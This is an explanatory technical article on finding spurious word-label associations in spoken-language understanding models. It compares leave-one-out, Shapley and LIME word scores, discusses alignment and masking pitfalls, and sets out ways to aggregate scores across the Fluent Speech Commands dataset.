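# Dataset-wide word attribution in spoken-language understanding models: finding spurious links between words and labels

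## Background: models that act on speech, and word-label associations

A spoken-language understanding (SLU) model takes a recording of speech and assigns a label for its meaning, such as the emotion in the speaker's voice or, in a voice assistant, the action the speaker wants. Dataset-wide word attribution scores how much each spoken word in each recording pushed the model towards a label, then combines the scores over a whole dataset to show which words the model associates with which labels. Some of these associations make sense, but the method is mostly of interest for finding the others, which point to a fault in the model or its training data.

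### From a recording to a label

*Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features* (Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues, 2024) gives the example command "Turn up the bedroom heat". The model has to predict the action "increase", the object "heat" and the location "bedroom". Action, object and location are slots, parts of the meaning that the model predicts separately, and their three values together make up the intent. A command that mentions no room gets the location "none". Other devices need other slots. For a coffee machine, *Speech Model Pre-training for End-to-End Spoken Language Understanding* (Lugosch, Ravanelli and colleagues, 2019) suggests a drink, a size and a list of additions.

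Engineers build SLU systems in two ways. In a pipeline, a speech recogniser transcribes the speech and a second, text-only model picks the label. The usual criticism is that the recogniser's errors carry over to the second model. Saxon, Choudhary and colleagues (2021) note in *End-to-End Spoken Language Understanding for Generalized Voice Assistants* that the two modules are trained separately, so the text model can interpret a wrong transcript correctly and still fail the user. Billa (2026) gives an example in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*. The recogniser turned "mountie" into "Amante" in a question whose answer was Toronto, and the language model, without the Canadian clue, answered New York.

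An end-to-end model is a single network that maps audio directly to the label. Lugosch and colleagues give several reasons to use one: training directly optimises label prediction, the network doesn't have to produce an accurate transcript, and it can use tone of voice, which a transcript leaves out.

When a pipeline fails, an engineer can read the transcript, see which half went wrong, change a word and run the second half again. An end-to-end model has no transcript to inspect, only arrays of numbers between the sound and the answer. This is true even of models that were first trained to recognize words. Lugosch and colleagues trained the lower layers of their network to predict phonemes and words from 960 hours of other speech, but discarded the parts that made those predictions before training it on commands. Finding out which words mattered therefore requires going back to the recording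 and working with word segments, the stretches of audio between the start and end times of each spoken word.

As of 2025, the standard design for an SLU task was a speech encoder, a network pre-trained on large amounts of speech, followed by a small task-specific "head" that makes the prediction. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) surveys this design and the shift from it towards general models that accept speech and follow instructions in ordinary language. One common type attaches a speech encoder to a large language model.

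In 2026 the pipeline, the encoder with a head and the speech language model are all in use. Peng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Spoken Function Calling*, replace intents and slots with function calls, which the model composes from definitions in its prompt. In a pipeline with the recogniser Whisper, the language model Qwen3-32B got 49% of requests entirely right on their main test set, compared with 64% when it was given the correct text. GPT-4o-Audio, an older model that takes audio directly, got 68%, and a 7-billion-parameter model they trained for the task got 74%. On the text side, Kuo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *An Effective Spoken Language Understanding Approach Leveraging Query-Adaptive Intent Detection*, look for better ways to choose the worked examples given to a language model before it labels a transcript.

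Speech language models may differ less from pipelines internally than the diagrams suggest. Billa compared several of them with pipelines built around the same language model. One, Ultravox, agreed with its pipeline almost perfectly on sorting news by topic (0.93 on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance). Billa then deleted the directions that predict text from the internal states of two of the models. Accuracy fell to almost nothing on every task, while deleting the same number of random directions lowered Ultravox's accuracy on the news task by only four points. So at least these two models seem to use words internally, which gives some support to explaining speech models word by word. But this does not recover the transcript, since only about a third of the text fragments that Billa decoded from Ultravox's last layer occurred in what the speaker had said.

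Pastor and colleagues studied models that consist of an encoder with a head, and Billa's result may not apply to them. For voice commands, they used a version of wav2vec 2.0, a popular speech encoder, that was already fine-tuned on the Fluent Speech Commands dataset.

### The Fluent Speech Commands dataset

Lugosch and colleagues released Fluent Speech Commands in 2019 because researchers had no good public data for end-to-end SLU. It has 30,043 English recordings from 97 speakers, about 19 hours in all, of typical commands for a smart home or virtual assistant. The recordings contain only 248 distinct sentences, each recorded about 121 times on average, and Saxon and colleagues report a total vocabulary of 124 words.

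To collect the sentences, the researchers asked employees of the company Fluent.ai how they would phrase a given request. Crowdworkers read the sentences aloud, and other crowdworkers removed recordings that were unintelligible or had the wrong phrase. The labels cover 31 intents, each a combination of action, object and location. For example, "turn on the lights", "switch the lights on" and "lights on" all have the action "activate", the object "lights" and the location "none".

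Lugosch and colleagues divided the data by speaker. The training set has 23,132 recordings from 77 people, the validation set, used for tuning, has 3,118 from another 10, and the test set has 3,793 from the remaining 10. The test set is therefore a fair test of how models handle new voices, but not new wordings, because every test sentence also occurs in training, as Arora, Ostapenko and colleagues (2021) point out in *Rethinking End-to-End Evaluation of Decomposable Tasks*.

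Lugosch and colleagues reached 98.8% accuracy on this benchmark in 2019, counting a recording as correct only if all three slots were right, and by 2021 several end-to-end systems had passed 99%. Saxon and colleagues call the benchmark simple, which is convenient for studying word-label associations because a person can go through its vocabulary of 124 words by hand.

### Genuine and spurious associations

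In film reviews, the words "wonderful" and "Spielberg" both tend to appear with positive ratings. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, use this pair to distinguish genuine from spurious associations between words and labels. The association is genuine for "wonderful" because the word's meaning is a reason for the label. It is spurious for "Spielberg" because naming the director is not praise. His name appears with positive ratings because he has made many well-liked films.

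They tell the two apart by asking whether, "all else being equal", one would expect the word to be a determining factor in assigning the label. A practical way to apply this test is to swap the word and keep the rest of the sentence. Replacing "refreshing" with "rare" in "it's refreshing to see a movie that" removes the suggestion of a good review, while replacing "Spielberg" with "Kevin" in a remark about a film's direction does not change the sentiment.

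The same test works on commands. Replacing "bedroom" with "kitchen" in "Turn up the bedroom heat" changes the location, so the link between the word "bedroom" and the label "bedroom" is genuine. Replacing "switch" with "turn" in "switch on the lights" doesn't change any label, so if "switch" happens to be associated with the label "activate" in some set of recordings, that link is spurious.

The test relies on human judgement. Wang and Culotta say they are simplifying to avoid old arguments about causality, and they had two people label each word. The two agreed on 96% of the words, and most of their disagreements were over slang and abbreviations. That is reassuring for film reviews and abusive comments, but short commands have awkward cases of their own, such as "up", which means "increase" after "turn" and little by itself.

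### Correlation, reliance and score

A word and a label are correlated when they occur together in the data more often than chance would give, which can be checked by counting, without a model. A trained model relies on a word when its prediction depends on that word. An attribution score is an attempt to measure this reliance. People easily infer one of these from another, and the inference is often wrong.

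In a small experiment by Lugosch and colleagues, pre-trained models did not follow a correlation in their training data. The data had 273 recordings of only three phrases: "turn on the lights", "turn off the lights" and "switch on the lights", so "switch" always went with turning the lights on. The researchers then tried "switch off the lights". A model that relied on "switch" would have turned the lights on. The pre-trained models got 97% right on a validation set where the new phrase outnumbered the old ones, so "off" outweighed any weight they put on "switch".

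A speech model can also tie a word to a label through sound alone, without any correlation between them in the training data. Lugosch and colleagues report that a model trained on commands with "bedroom" and "washroom" picks the bedroom when given "bathroom", a word that never occurred in its training data. "Bathroom" sounds more like "bedroom" than like "washroom". Counting words and labels in the training transcripts would not reveal this link.

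A word's attribution score can also differ from how much the model relies on that word. The usual way to compute a score is to silence the word's segment and measure how far the label's probability falls. But this leaves a silent gap in the recording, and the probability may fall because of the gap rather than the missing word. Even a perfectly accurate score would not show whether the link is genuine or spurious, because it measures how much a word counts, not whether it should. In Wang and Culotta's simplest review classifier, the surname of the action-film actor Steven Seagal had a larger weight than the word "failure".

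### Why test accuracy does not expose a shortcut

A model that predicts from a spurious association is using a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts more broadly, as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In one of their examples, a network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal marker on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because pneumonia rates differed between hospitals.

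They also built a toy version in which a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. The network does very well on new pictures made the same way, but does no better than guessing when the positions are changed. At least three rules fit the original pictures: using shape, counting white pixels (the moons are smaller), or using position. All three also work on any test set made the same way, so a high score there doesn't show which rule the network learned.

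The lights example works the same way. One possible rule is that "off" means deactivate and anything else means activate. Another is that "switch" always means activate, and "on" and "off" matter only when "switch" is absent. Both rules label all three training phrases correctly, so recording those phrases with a thousand new speakers would not show which one a model had learned. The fourth phrase would, because the two rules give it different labels.

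For this reason, Wang and Culotta do not expect removing spurious words from a classifier to raise its accuracy on a random sample. They score the classifier separately on sentences where a spurious word should mislead it, such as negative reviews that mention Spielberg. This works well once you have a suspect word. Finding suspect words is harder, and attribution scores are supposed to do that.

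### From one recording to the whole dataset

The attribution scores for a single recording make up a local explanation. For "Turn up the bedroom heat", Pastor and colleagues found that "up" had the highest score for the action "increase", at 0.545, and that "bedroom" scored 0.997 for the location, close to the maximum of 1. Both words are relevant to their labels, but one example doesn't establish that the model relies on the right words in other recordings.

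Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, tested whether a model's general behavior can be inferred from one explanation, using a text model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. In one review, "memorable" had a score of 0.48 and "for" had almost none, which suggests that the model gives strongly positive words a lot of weight and ignores filler. They turned the claim about positive words into a rule that any word more positive than "memorable" should score at least 0.48. The rule held 3.1% of the time across the test data. To make it hold 90% of the time, they had to widen the range to between -0.01 and 1, which is too wide to be informative. The claim about filler held more often, but more than a third of filler words had scores that were not negligible. One explanation was therefore not enough to infer how the model treats words in general.

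A word ranking combines the scores that each word received for a label across all the recordings in a dataset, usually by averaging, and lists the words in order. In the ranking that Pastor and colleagues made for the action slot, "cooler" stood out for "decrease" and "newspaper" for "bring", both of which are sensible. "Pause" was tied to "deactivate", as it should be, but also to "decrease", a link that examining the single recording "Turn up the bedroom heat" would not have revealed.

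## How each spoken word gets a score

The link between "pause" and "decrease" is an average over many local explanations, so it can't be better than the scores in those explanations. Pastor and colleagues get these scores by silencing words, so they first need to know when the speaker said each word.

### Cutting the recording into words

The wav2vec 2.0 model they studied takes in a waveform with no marks for where words begin and end, so they use WhisperX to transcribe the recording and time the words. WhisperX finds the stretches that contain speech and passes them to Whisper, which produces the transcript but gives times only for whole utterances. A second model then estimates which phoneme the speaker is producing at each moment. A phoneme is the smallest unit of sound that distinguishes one word from another. *WhisperX* (2023) uses dynamic time warping to line up the transcript's phonemes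 with these estimates, keeping them in order. Each word runs from the start of its first phoneme to the end of its last.

"Turn up the bedroom heat" has five segments, one for each word. The pauses between words and the quiet at either end get no score, because Pastor and colleagues assume that audio without words doesn't affect the prediction. This is doubtful, because pauses and intonation can change the meaning, as in the pair "You got the joke right" and "You got the joke, right?" from *Explainability for Speech Models* (Fucci, Savoldi and colleagues, 2024). A model could also use background noise as a shortcut, like the X-ray network that used a metal marker to recognise the hospital. Some of that noise would be in the pauses, which this method doesn't score.

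### Silencing one word at a time

The simpler of their two scoring methods is leave-one-out. They set every audio sample in one word segment to zero, run the model again and subtract:

r(xᵢ) = f(y = k | x) − f(y = k | x without xᵢ)

Here x is the recording, xᵢ is the segment of word i, and f(y = k | x) is the probability that the model gives to label k. "Without" means that the segment is silenced rather than cut out, because a shorter recording might itself affect the prediction. The score lies between −1 and 1, and is positive if the word raised the probability of the label and negative if it lowered it. The label k is always the one the model predicted, so for a misclassified command the scores measure how each word affected the probability of the wrong label.

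Leave-one-out runs the model once on the original audio and once with each word silenced, so a five-word command needs six runs. The Python library ferret includes this method, and its *Speech XAI* page describes how to use it. The user supplies a model and an audio file and selects leave-one-out with a single setting.

Pastor and colleagues published these scores for "Turn up the bedroom heat":

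| Predicted label | Turn | up | the | bedroom | heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| action: increase | 0.250 | 0.545 | 0.260 | 0.139 | 0.021 |
| object: heat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.550 |
| location: bedroom | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.087 | 0.997 | 0.323 |

These are probably leave-one-out scores, since the paper uses this command to illustrate that method. If so, the 0.997 for "bedroom" means the location had a probability of at least 0.997 before the word was silenced and at most 0.003 afterwards, so the model relied almost entirely on that word to predict the location. Silencing "up" lowered the probability of "increase" by only 0.545, so as much as 0.455 may have remained.

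Pastor and colleagues call these scores reasonable, and the top word in each row is the one most people would pick. Some of the other scores are odd. "The" scores slightly higher than "turn" for the action, though it doesn't indicate whether to increase or decrease anything, and "heat" scores 0.323 for the location. Either the model uses these words in some way that isn't obvious, or silencing them alters something else in the recording.

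The scores in a row also don't add up to the probability of the label. They come to 1.215 for the action and 1.415 for the location, though a probability can't fall by more than 1. The sum is too high when the model needs several words together, because silencing any one of them removes most of the label's probability, so each gets nearly full credit. When any one of several words is enough, none of them gets credit.

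### Two words with the same cue

Suppose a command contains "louder" and "up", and the model gives "increase" a probability of 0.98. The probability stays at 0.98 when either word alone is silenced, but drops to 0.10 when both are. Leave-one-out gives each word a score of 0.98 − 0.98 = 0. Someone reading the scores would conclude that neither word matters, even though together they account for 0.88 of the probability.

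Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, describe this failure in general terms and compare leave-one-out with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players. To compute it for words, all of them are silenced and then restored one by one, and the amount each word adds when it comes back is recorded. This is repeated for every possible order, and each word's score is its average. Whichever of "louder" and "up" comes back first adds 0.88, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.44. Leave-one-out uses only the orders in which the word comes back last, after the other has already added the 0.88.

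Leave-one-out can miss shortcuts. If a model predicts "activate" when it detects either "switch" or "on", leave-one-out gives both words a score of 0 in every recording of "switch on the lights". The shortcut stays hidden unless the dataset also has commands with "switch" but without "on".

Exact Shapley values are practical to compute for voice commands because the commands are short. Five words can be silent or audible in only 32 combinations, so the exact values take 32 runs of the model, and ten words take 1,024. The usual objection to Shapley values is that they take too long to compute, which is a stronger objection for long texts. These have far too many combinations of words to try, so people sample some of the orders and accept an estimate. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which describes 26 explanation methods as variations on removing parts of the input, calls the Shapley value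 the most complete summary of a model but notes that it is slow to compute and can be hard for users to interpret.

### What LIME does instead

Pastor and colleagues chose LIME as their second method, and it also silences several words at once. They make 1,000 copies of a recording, silence a random set of words in each, and record the probability that the model gives to the label. Then they fit a linear formula that predicts this probability from which words are audible:

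probability ≈ b₀ + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + … + bₙzₙ

Each z is 1 if its word is audible and 0 if the word is silent, and the coefficient b on that z is the word's score. The formula is fitted by ridge regression, which is ordinary least squares with a small penalty on large coefficients.

*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) studies the standard version of LIME for text mathematically. To make each copy, this version picks at random how many words to remove, then which ones. It gives more weight to copies that stay close to the original. In a five-word sentence with the default setting, a copy with one word missing has a weight of 0.91, one with three missing has 0.34, and one with all five missing has a weight close to zero.

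Mardaoui and Garreau derive a formula for the scores that LIME approaches when the number of copies is large. In the example of "louder" and "up" in a five-word command, the formula gives those two words about 0.30 each. The other three words have no effect but get about 0.04 each, because LIME's linear model can't represent "either word is enough" and spreads part of the error over them.

| Method | "louder" and "up", each | The other three words, each |
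|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.44 | 0 |
| LIME, default weights | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| LIME, all copies weighted equally | 0.48 | 0.04 |

LIME finds the two words that leave-one-out misses, but their scores depend on the weighting. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose it. In one of their examples, the word "came" had a negative score under a narrow weighting and a positive one under the default. Reassuringly, they also prove that if a model only checks whether one particular word is present, LIME gives that word a score of 1 and every other word 0.

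Pastor and colleagues acknowledge that LIME's scores can also vary from run to run because the copies are random. This is avoidable for short commands. A thousand copies of a five-word command contain at most 32 different recordings, so one could run each of them once instead of sampling at random.

### Testing the scores by silencing more words

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model relied on. Pastor and colleagues measured it with two tests that other researchers had developed for text. For comprehensiveness, they silenced the highest-scoring words step by step and averaged the fall in the label's probability. A large fall is good because it means the model relied on those words. For sufficiency, they silenced all but the highest-scoring words and measured the fall again, this time counting a small fall as good.

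Both tests used the Fluent Speech Commands test set and samples from two other datasets. One sample was 1,441 recordings from ITALIC, a collection of Italian commands with 60 intents. The other was 942 utterances from IEMOCAP, which has acted conversations with emotion labels. For comparison, every word also got a random score between −1 and 1. In the table, L1O means leave-one-out.

| Label | Compr. L1O | Compr. LIME | Compr. random | Suff. L1O | Suff. LIME | Suff. random |
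|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent: action | 0.623 | 0.638 | 0.299 | 0.161 | 0.165 | 0.483 |
| Fluent: object | 0.627 | 0.663 | 0.251 | 0.086 | 0.077 | 0.447 |
| Fluent: location | 0.467 | 0.481 | 0.192 | 0.063 | 0.054 | 0.338 |
| ITALIC: intent | 0.693 | 0.723 | 0.325 | 0.158 | 0.139 | 0.558 |
| IEMOCAP: emotion | 0.507 | 0.484 | 0.274 | 0.310 | 0.264 | 0.454 |

Both methods do much better than random scores in every case. LIME beats leave-one-out in eight of the ten comparisons, usually by a small margin. The gap is smaller than the redundancy example might suggest, perhaps because few of these commands give the same cue twice.

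Emotion recognition has the worst sufficiency scores, which is unsurprising because people express much of their emotion through their voice. One speaker in IEMOCAP said "It's really romantic" cheerfully, while laughing, and the model correctly chose "happy". LIME gave "really" a score of 0.24, "romantic" 0.04 and "it's" −0.02, so no single word explains much of that prediction.

Beating random scores is easy, though, and these tests are partly circular. Pastor and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations and the faithfulness measures both rely on masking. If silencing "the" disrupts the model's prediction because of the sudden gap, "the" gets a high score. The comprehensiveness test then silences "the" again, which disrupts the prediction again, and the score appears faithful. The researchers argue that the comparison between leave-one-out and LIME still holds, since both have the same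 advantage. But the tests can't show whether the model relied on a word's meaning or reacted to the gap left by silencing it.

A method that relies on masking can still do badly on a masking test. *Listening with Attention* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of explaining Whisper's transcriptions and included a test that masks the highest-scoring parts of the audio. LIME came last of eight methods, scoring 0.72, where lower is better. Masking one stretch of time after another scored 0.60, and the paper's own method, which uses the model's internal attention weights, scored 0.45. Because the test was on transcription, the results are weak evidence about which method is best for a five-word command, but they are a reason not to treat LIME's small lead in the table as settled.

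### Plausibility is the wrong test for finding shortcuts

Pastor and colleagues also tested plausibility, meaning how reasonable the explanations look to people. They recruited 35 participants from university courses and research laboratories, most of whom had at least moderate experience with machine learning. When the participants saw a LIME explanation next to a random one, all of them preferred LIME's, in both English and Italian. They then rated ten explanations from each dataset on a scale from 1 (not plausible at all) to 4 (very plausible). The average ratings were 3.13 for Fluent Speech Commands and 3.37 for ITALIC.

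Participants were told to consider whether a word's score matched their expectations and whether they would have given the same explanation themselves. The ratings therefore depend on the model as well as the explanation. An accurate explanation gets a high rating if the model relies on words that a person would pick, but a low rating if the model relies on a shortcut.

If a model uses "switch" to predict "activate", a faithful explanation of its answer to "switch on the lights" would give the top score to "switch". People would prefer an explanation that gives the top score to "on", even though it is false. Tuning an explanation method for better ratings would therefore train it to hide the associations that a dataset-wide ranking is supposed to uncover. If the scores are faithful, the high ratings do suggest that the model mostly used sensible words in those twenty recordings, but the ratings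 can't establish that the scores are faithful.

### Wrong words and wrong times

Removing a word is harder in audio than in written text, where each word's letters are separate from those of other words. The method first has to find the word in the recording, and this can fail in several ways.

The first risk is a wrong transcript. The standard measure, word error rate, counts wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words actually spoken. Pastor and colleagues report WhisperX error rates of 1.72% on Fluent Speech Commands, 7.49% on ITALIC and 15.77% on IEMOCAP. If WhisperX writes "color" where the speaker said "cooler", the score for that stretch of audio may be right but is assigned to the wrong word. A word that WhisperX misses gets no score. This should be a minor problem on Fluent Speech Commands but a larger one on IEMOCAP, where there is roughly one error for every six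 words. One can avoid it by aligning the dataset's own correct transcripts, as Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) did in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*.

A wrong word in a transcript can also shift the timing of the correct words near it, because many aligners fit the whole transcript to the audio along a single path (Vaidya, Bailey and colleagues, 2026, *FuseAlign*).

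Even with a correct transcript, the word boundaries are only estimates. In *Montreal Forced Aligner and the state of speech-to-text alignment in 2026*, McAuliffe, Gunter and colleagues (2026) tested the latest version of their own tool, the Montreal Forced Aligner, on recordings with hand-marked boundaries. Its word boundaries were off by 19 to 25 milliseconds on average on two English sets, the read sentences of TIMIT and the interviews of Buckeye. WhisperX is probably less precise. Vaidya and colleagues count it among the aligners that aren't trained to find exact word boundaries and often do worse than dedicated aligners when small errors matter. They also warn that published comparisons can make an aligner look better than it is. *Tradition or Innovation* (2024), for example, scored only words that WhisperX and one other system had recognised correctly, which may leave out the hardest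 ones. In the tests in *CrisperWhisper* (2024), background noise reduced the accuracy of WhisperX's word times more than that of Whisper's own.

The effect of a boundary error depends on where it falls. Vaidya and colleagues, writing about editing recordings, note that a boundary in the wrong part of a pause does no harm. An error of tens of milliseconds can clip a consonant, and one of a few hundred can reach into the next word. In attribution, a segment that is too short leaves part of the word audible, so the score comes out too low. If the segment is too long, it also silences part of a neighbouring word and picks up some of that word's score. The word "the" may have scored 0.260 for "increase" because it directly follows "up", and a slightly early boundary would have silenced the end of "up" as well.

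Better aligners would remove much of this error. *Where Words Begin and End* (2026) reports an average error of 10.5 milliseconds on TIMIT for a version of Whisper trained on human-marked boundaries, compared with 19.1 for the Montreal Forced Aligner. An easier precaution is to treat very short segments as unreliable. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026), which also silences single words, widens the mask to the whole gap between the neighbouring words when the aligner assigns a word less than 60 milliseconds. It skips the recording if that gap is under 80 milliseconds.

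### Sounds that run together

Even a perfect aligner couldn't fully separate neighboring words, because speakers start to shape the next sound before they finish the current one. The end of "the" already contains a trace of the "b" in "bedroom", which remains when "bedroom" is silenced and disappears when "the" is.

Fucci and colleagues go further and object to scoring words directly. Speech models process audio in samples or in frames of a few hundredths of a second, and it is unclear whether they rely on stretches shorter or longer than a word. Cutting the audio into words beforehand builds a human assumption into the result. They recommend scoring the smallest possible pieces, then adding up the scores within each word.

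Adding up scores from small pieces is more careful in principle, but it has worked badly in practice for voice commands. Shen and colleagues found that scores from silencing whole words agreed acceptably between training runs, while the summed scores did not. They suggest that the effect of any one tiny piece is too small and noisy to measure, since the pieces around it carry much the same information. This is the redundancy problem again on a smaller scale, because silencing 10 milliseconds of "bedroom" leaves plenty of the word for the model to use. Silencing whole words therefore seems the better way to find words that a model ties to labels, though the edges of the words are blurred.

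### Silence as an unnatural input

Setting samples to zero produces total silence that begins and ends abruptly, whereas a normal recording always has some hiss or room noise. A model trained on ordinary speech may never have received such an input. *TS-MULE* (2021), which adapts LIME to time series, warns that replacement values unlike the training data can change a model's output arbitrarily. Its alternatives to zeros include average values, local noise and straight lines drawn across the gap.

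None of these is neutral either. Noise might resemble a consonant, and averaging speech sounds produces a sound that no one makes. *Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026), which uses Shapley values to compare how much speech recognisers rely on sound and on video of the speaker, acknowledges that zeros may not properly represent missing input. It defends using them on the grounds that it masks every model in the same way and only compares the results. That works for comparing two kinds of input within a model, but less well for comparing words, because a gap in the middle of a loud vowel disturbs the signal more than a gap in a quiet stretch.

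One can at least repeat the measurement with different replacements and see whether the result holds up.

### Replacing words with silence, noise and music

*Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions* (Sailor, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six speech recognisers by replacing single words or short phrases in recordings with silence, noise or music. The edges of each replacement were faded over 20 milliseconds to avoid an abrupt cut. The study covered 8,927 of these spans, taken from talks, meetings and audiobooks. Four of the recognisers, including Whisper, were specialised for transcription, and the other two were general speech language models.

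Their measure, the Acoustic Evidence Contribution (AEC), is close to leave-one-out but uses logarithms. Recognisers split words into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. For a word with K tokens:

AEC = (1/K) Σ [log p(token | earlier tokens, original audio) − log p(token | earlier tokens, edited audio)]

In both runs, the researchers supply the correct earlier tokens, so that only the audio differs. The exponential of the AEC is the factor by which the original audio makes the word more likely. If a one-token word's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the factor is 3, and if it falls only to 0.6, the factor is 1.5. Sailor and colleagues call the contribution high when the factor is above 2. Using a ratio matters when probabilities are low, since a fall from 0.10 to 0.01 gives a leave-one-out score of only 0.09 but a factor of 10.

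Editing a word had a very local effect on the scores, which is encouraging for word-level masking. With the threshold at 2, 69.8% of the edited spans had a high score, compared with 1.33% of untouched words at least two words away. The choice of replacement hardly mattered. An edited word scored higher than an untouched word from the same recording 90% of the time with silence and 91% with noise or music, compared with 50% expected by chance. These results show that the scores pick out the right place with all three replacements, but not that each word would get the same score from all three.

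More surprisingly, between 33% and 49% of the single words that the recognisers transcribed correctly, depending on the system, had a low score when silence replaced them. A low score means that the model still gave the word at least half its original probability without the word's own audio. Audio Flamingo Next, a general speech language model, had the lowest share of low-scoring words, and the specialised recogniser MERaLiON-3-ASR had the highest. Accuracy didn't predict this share. Granite Speech 4.1 had the lowest average error rate of the six systems, 5.2%, but the second-highest share of low-scoring words.

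Sailor and colleagues then let the models transcribe the edited recordings freely. The models still produced 76 to 83% of the lowest-scoring fifth of correct targets after silence replaced their audio, but only about 1% of the highest-scoring fifth. The score therefore predicts whether a model will still produce a word without its audio. The researchers do not conclude that the models produced the low-scoring words from context alone. Speech sounds run together, so some of the evidence may have survived in the neighbouring words.

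A speech language model that carries out commands may therefore still infer a word that has been silenced. If "up" is silent in "turn up the bedroom heat", the model might guess it from the rest of the sentence and still answer "increase". "Up" would then get a low score even though the model relies on its meaning. This resembles the case of "louder" and "up", except that the second cue here is the context. Shapley values and LIME help only partly. They also silence the context in some copies, which mixes the word's own effect with the effect of making the word harder to guess.

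The study measured transcription, not classification, so it doesn't show how often this happens with commands. A recogniser has to produce the missing word, and in the AEC calculation it also has the correct earlier words as text, which makes the word easier to guess. Pastor and colleagues' wav2vec 2.0 model has no such text and only has to choose a label, so the figure of 33 to 49% doesn't carry over to it. With a speech language model, a low score can be checked before it is taken to mean that the model doesn't use the word, by having the model transcribe the edited recording and seeing whether the silenced word still appears.

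## How word scores are combined over a dataset

Scoring every word in every test recording produces thousands of local explanations. A word ranking reduces them to one number for each word and label, either by averaging, which seems the obvious choice, or by another formula. Depending on the formula, the same scores can put "the", "pause" or "sock" at the top of the list.

### The plain mean

Pastor and colleagues use the plain mean. Before averaging, they put the transcripts in lowercase and remove punctuation, so that "Heat." and "heat" count as one word. For each word w and predicted label k they compute:

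mean(w, k) = (sum of w's scores in recordings with predicted label k) / n

Here n is the number of times w occurs in those recordings. The published ranking shows the 15 words with the highest means.

This clean-up leaves "light" and "lights" separate, and it does not correct transcription errors. If WhisperX once transcribes "pause" as "paws", then "paws" becomes a separate word with a single score, possibly a very high one.

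Ranking words by their mean score favors rare words, even when the transcripts are perfect. Suppose that a hundred words have no real influence on a label, but their scores scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2 because silencing any part of the audio slightly changes the model's output. The mean score will typically be about 0.01 away from zero for a word that occurs 400 times and about 0.1 away for a word that occurs four times, so the highest means will mostly belong to rare words.

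The usual remedy is a minimum count. Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, drop words that occur fewer than five times. That threshold would remove few words from Fluent Speech Commands. Its test set has 3,793 recordings of at most 248 sentences, or at least 15 recordings per sentence on average, so even a word that occurs in only one sentence will usually pass. Fifteen recordings of one sentence show how the model handles the word in different voices but not in different sentences, so a minimum number of distinct sentences would be a better safeguard.

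### Counting the occurrences that mattered

Mor and colleagues write the main alternatives to the mean in terms of counts. They study text classifiers with Anchor, an explanation method that gives a yes or no for each word instead of a score. Anchor keeps the word in place while a language model replaces other words in the document with plausible substitutes. If the classifier still gives the same label with high probability, the word is an "anchor", meaning roughly that it mattered. Two counts follow for each word w and label c:

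- A⁺(w, c) is the number of occurrences of w that mattered, in documents that the model labelled c.
- A⁻(w, c) is the number of occurrences in those documents that did not matter.

Applying a threshold to leave-one-out scores gives similar counts, but the counts depend on the threshold. In "Turn up the bedroom heat", a threshold of 0.3 marks only "up" as important for the label "increase", while 0.25 also marks "turn" and "the".

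Anchor checks whether a word is enough to keep the label, while leave-one-out checks whether the label changes when the word is removed. If either "switch" or "on" is enough for the model to predict "activate", both words are anchors in "switch on the lights", but leave-one-out gives each a score of 0.

The following invented counts are for three words in recordings that a model labelled "deactivate". The word "sock" appears because the model got one recording wrong.

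| Word | Occurrences | A⁺ | A⁻ | √A⁺ | A⁺/(A⁺ + A⁻) | q, with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 200 | 10 | 190 | **3.16** | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| pause | 12 | 9 | 3 | 3.00 | 0.75 | **0.88** |
| sock | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | **1.00** | 0.10 |

The square root of A⁺ comes from the original LIME paper. Taking the root doesn't change the order, so this formula ranks words by how often they mattered. "The" comes first because it had 200 chances to be marked. An explanation method that wrongly marks 5% of irrelevant words would mark "the" exactly this many times.

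The share, A⁺/(A⁺ + A⁻), corrects for the number of chances by dividing by it. But one success out of one gives a higher share than nine out of twelve, so "sock" ranks first. The share is the yes-or-no version of the plain mean and has the same problem with rare words.

### The probabilistic score

Mor and colleagues designed the score q to avoid both problems. They model the documents as the output of a simple random process. Where the real document has a word that didn't matter, the process draws a word from a background distribution p. Where it has an anchor, the process draws from a separate distribution q with probability α and otherwise from p, to allow for anchors that Anchor marked by mistake. They aim to find the p and q that make the real documents most likely.

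The solution is fairly intuitive. The background probability of a word is its share of all the occurrences that did not matter. Its share of the occurrences that did matter is a mixture of the two distributions, αq + (1 − α)p. Solving for q gives:

q(w, c) = (1/α) × A⁺(w, c)/ΣA⁺ − (1/α − 1) × A⁻(w, c)/ΣA⁻

The sums run over all words. In the example, ΣA⁺ is 20 and ΣA⁻ is 193. With α = 0.5, the formula doubles a word's share of the occurrences that mattered and subtracts its share of the rest:

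- "the": 2 × 10/20 − 190/193 = 0.02
- "pause": 2 × 9/20 − 3/193 = 0.88
- "sock": 2 × 1/20 − 0/193 = 0.10

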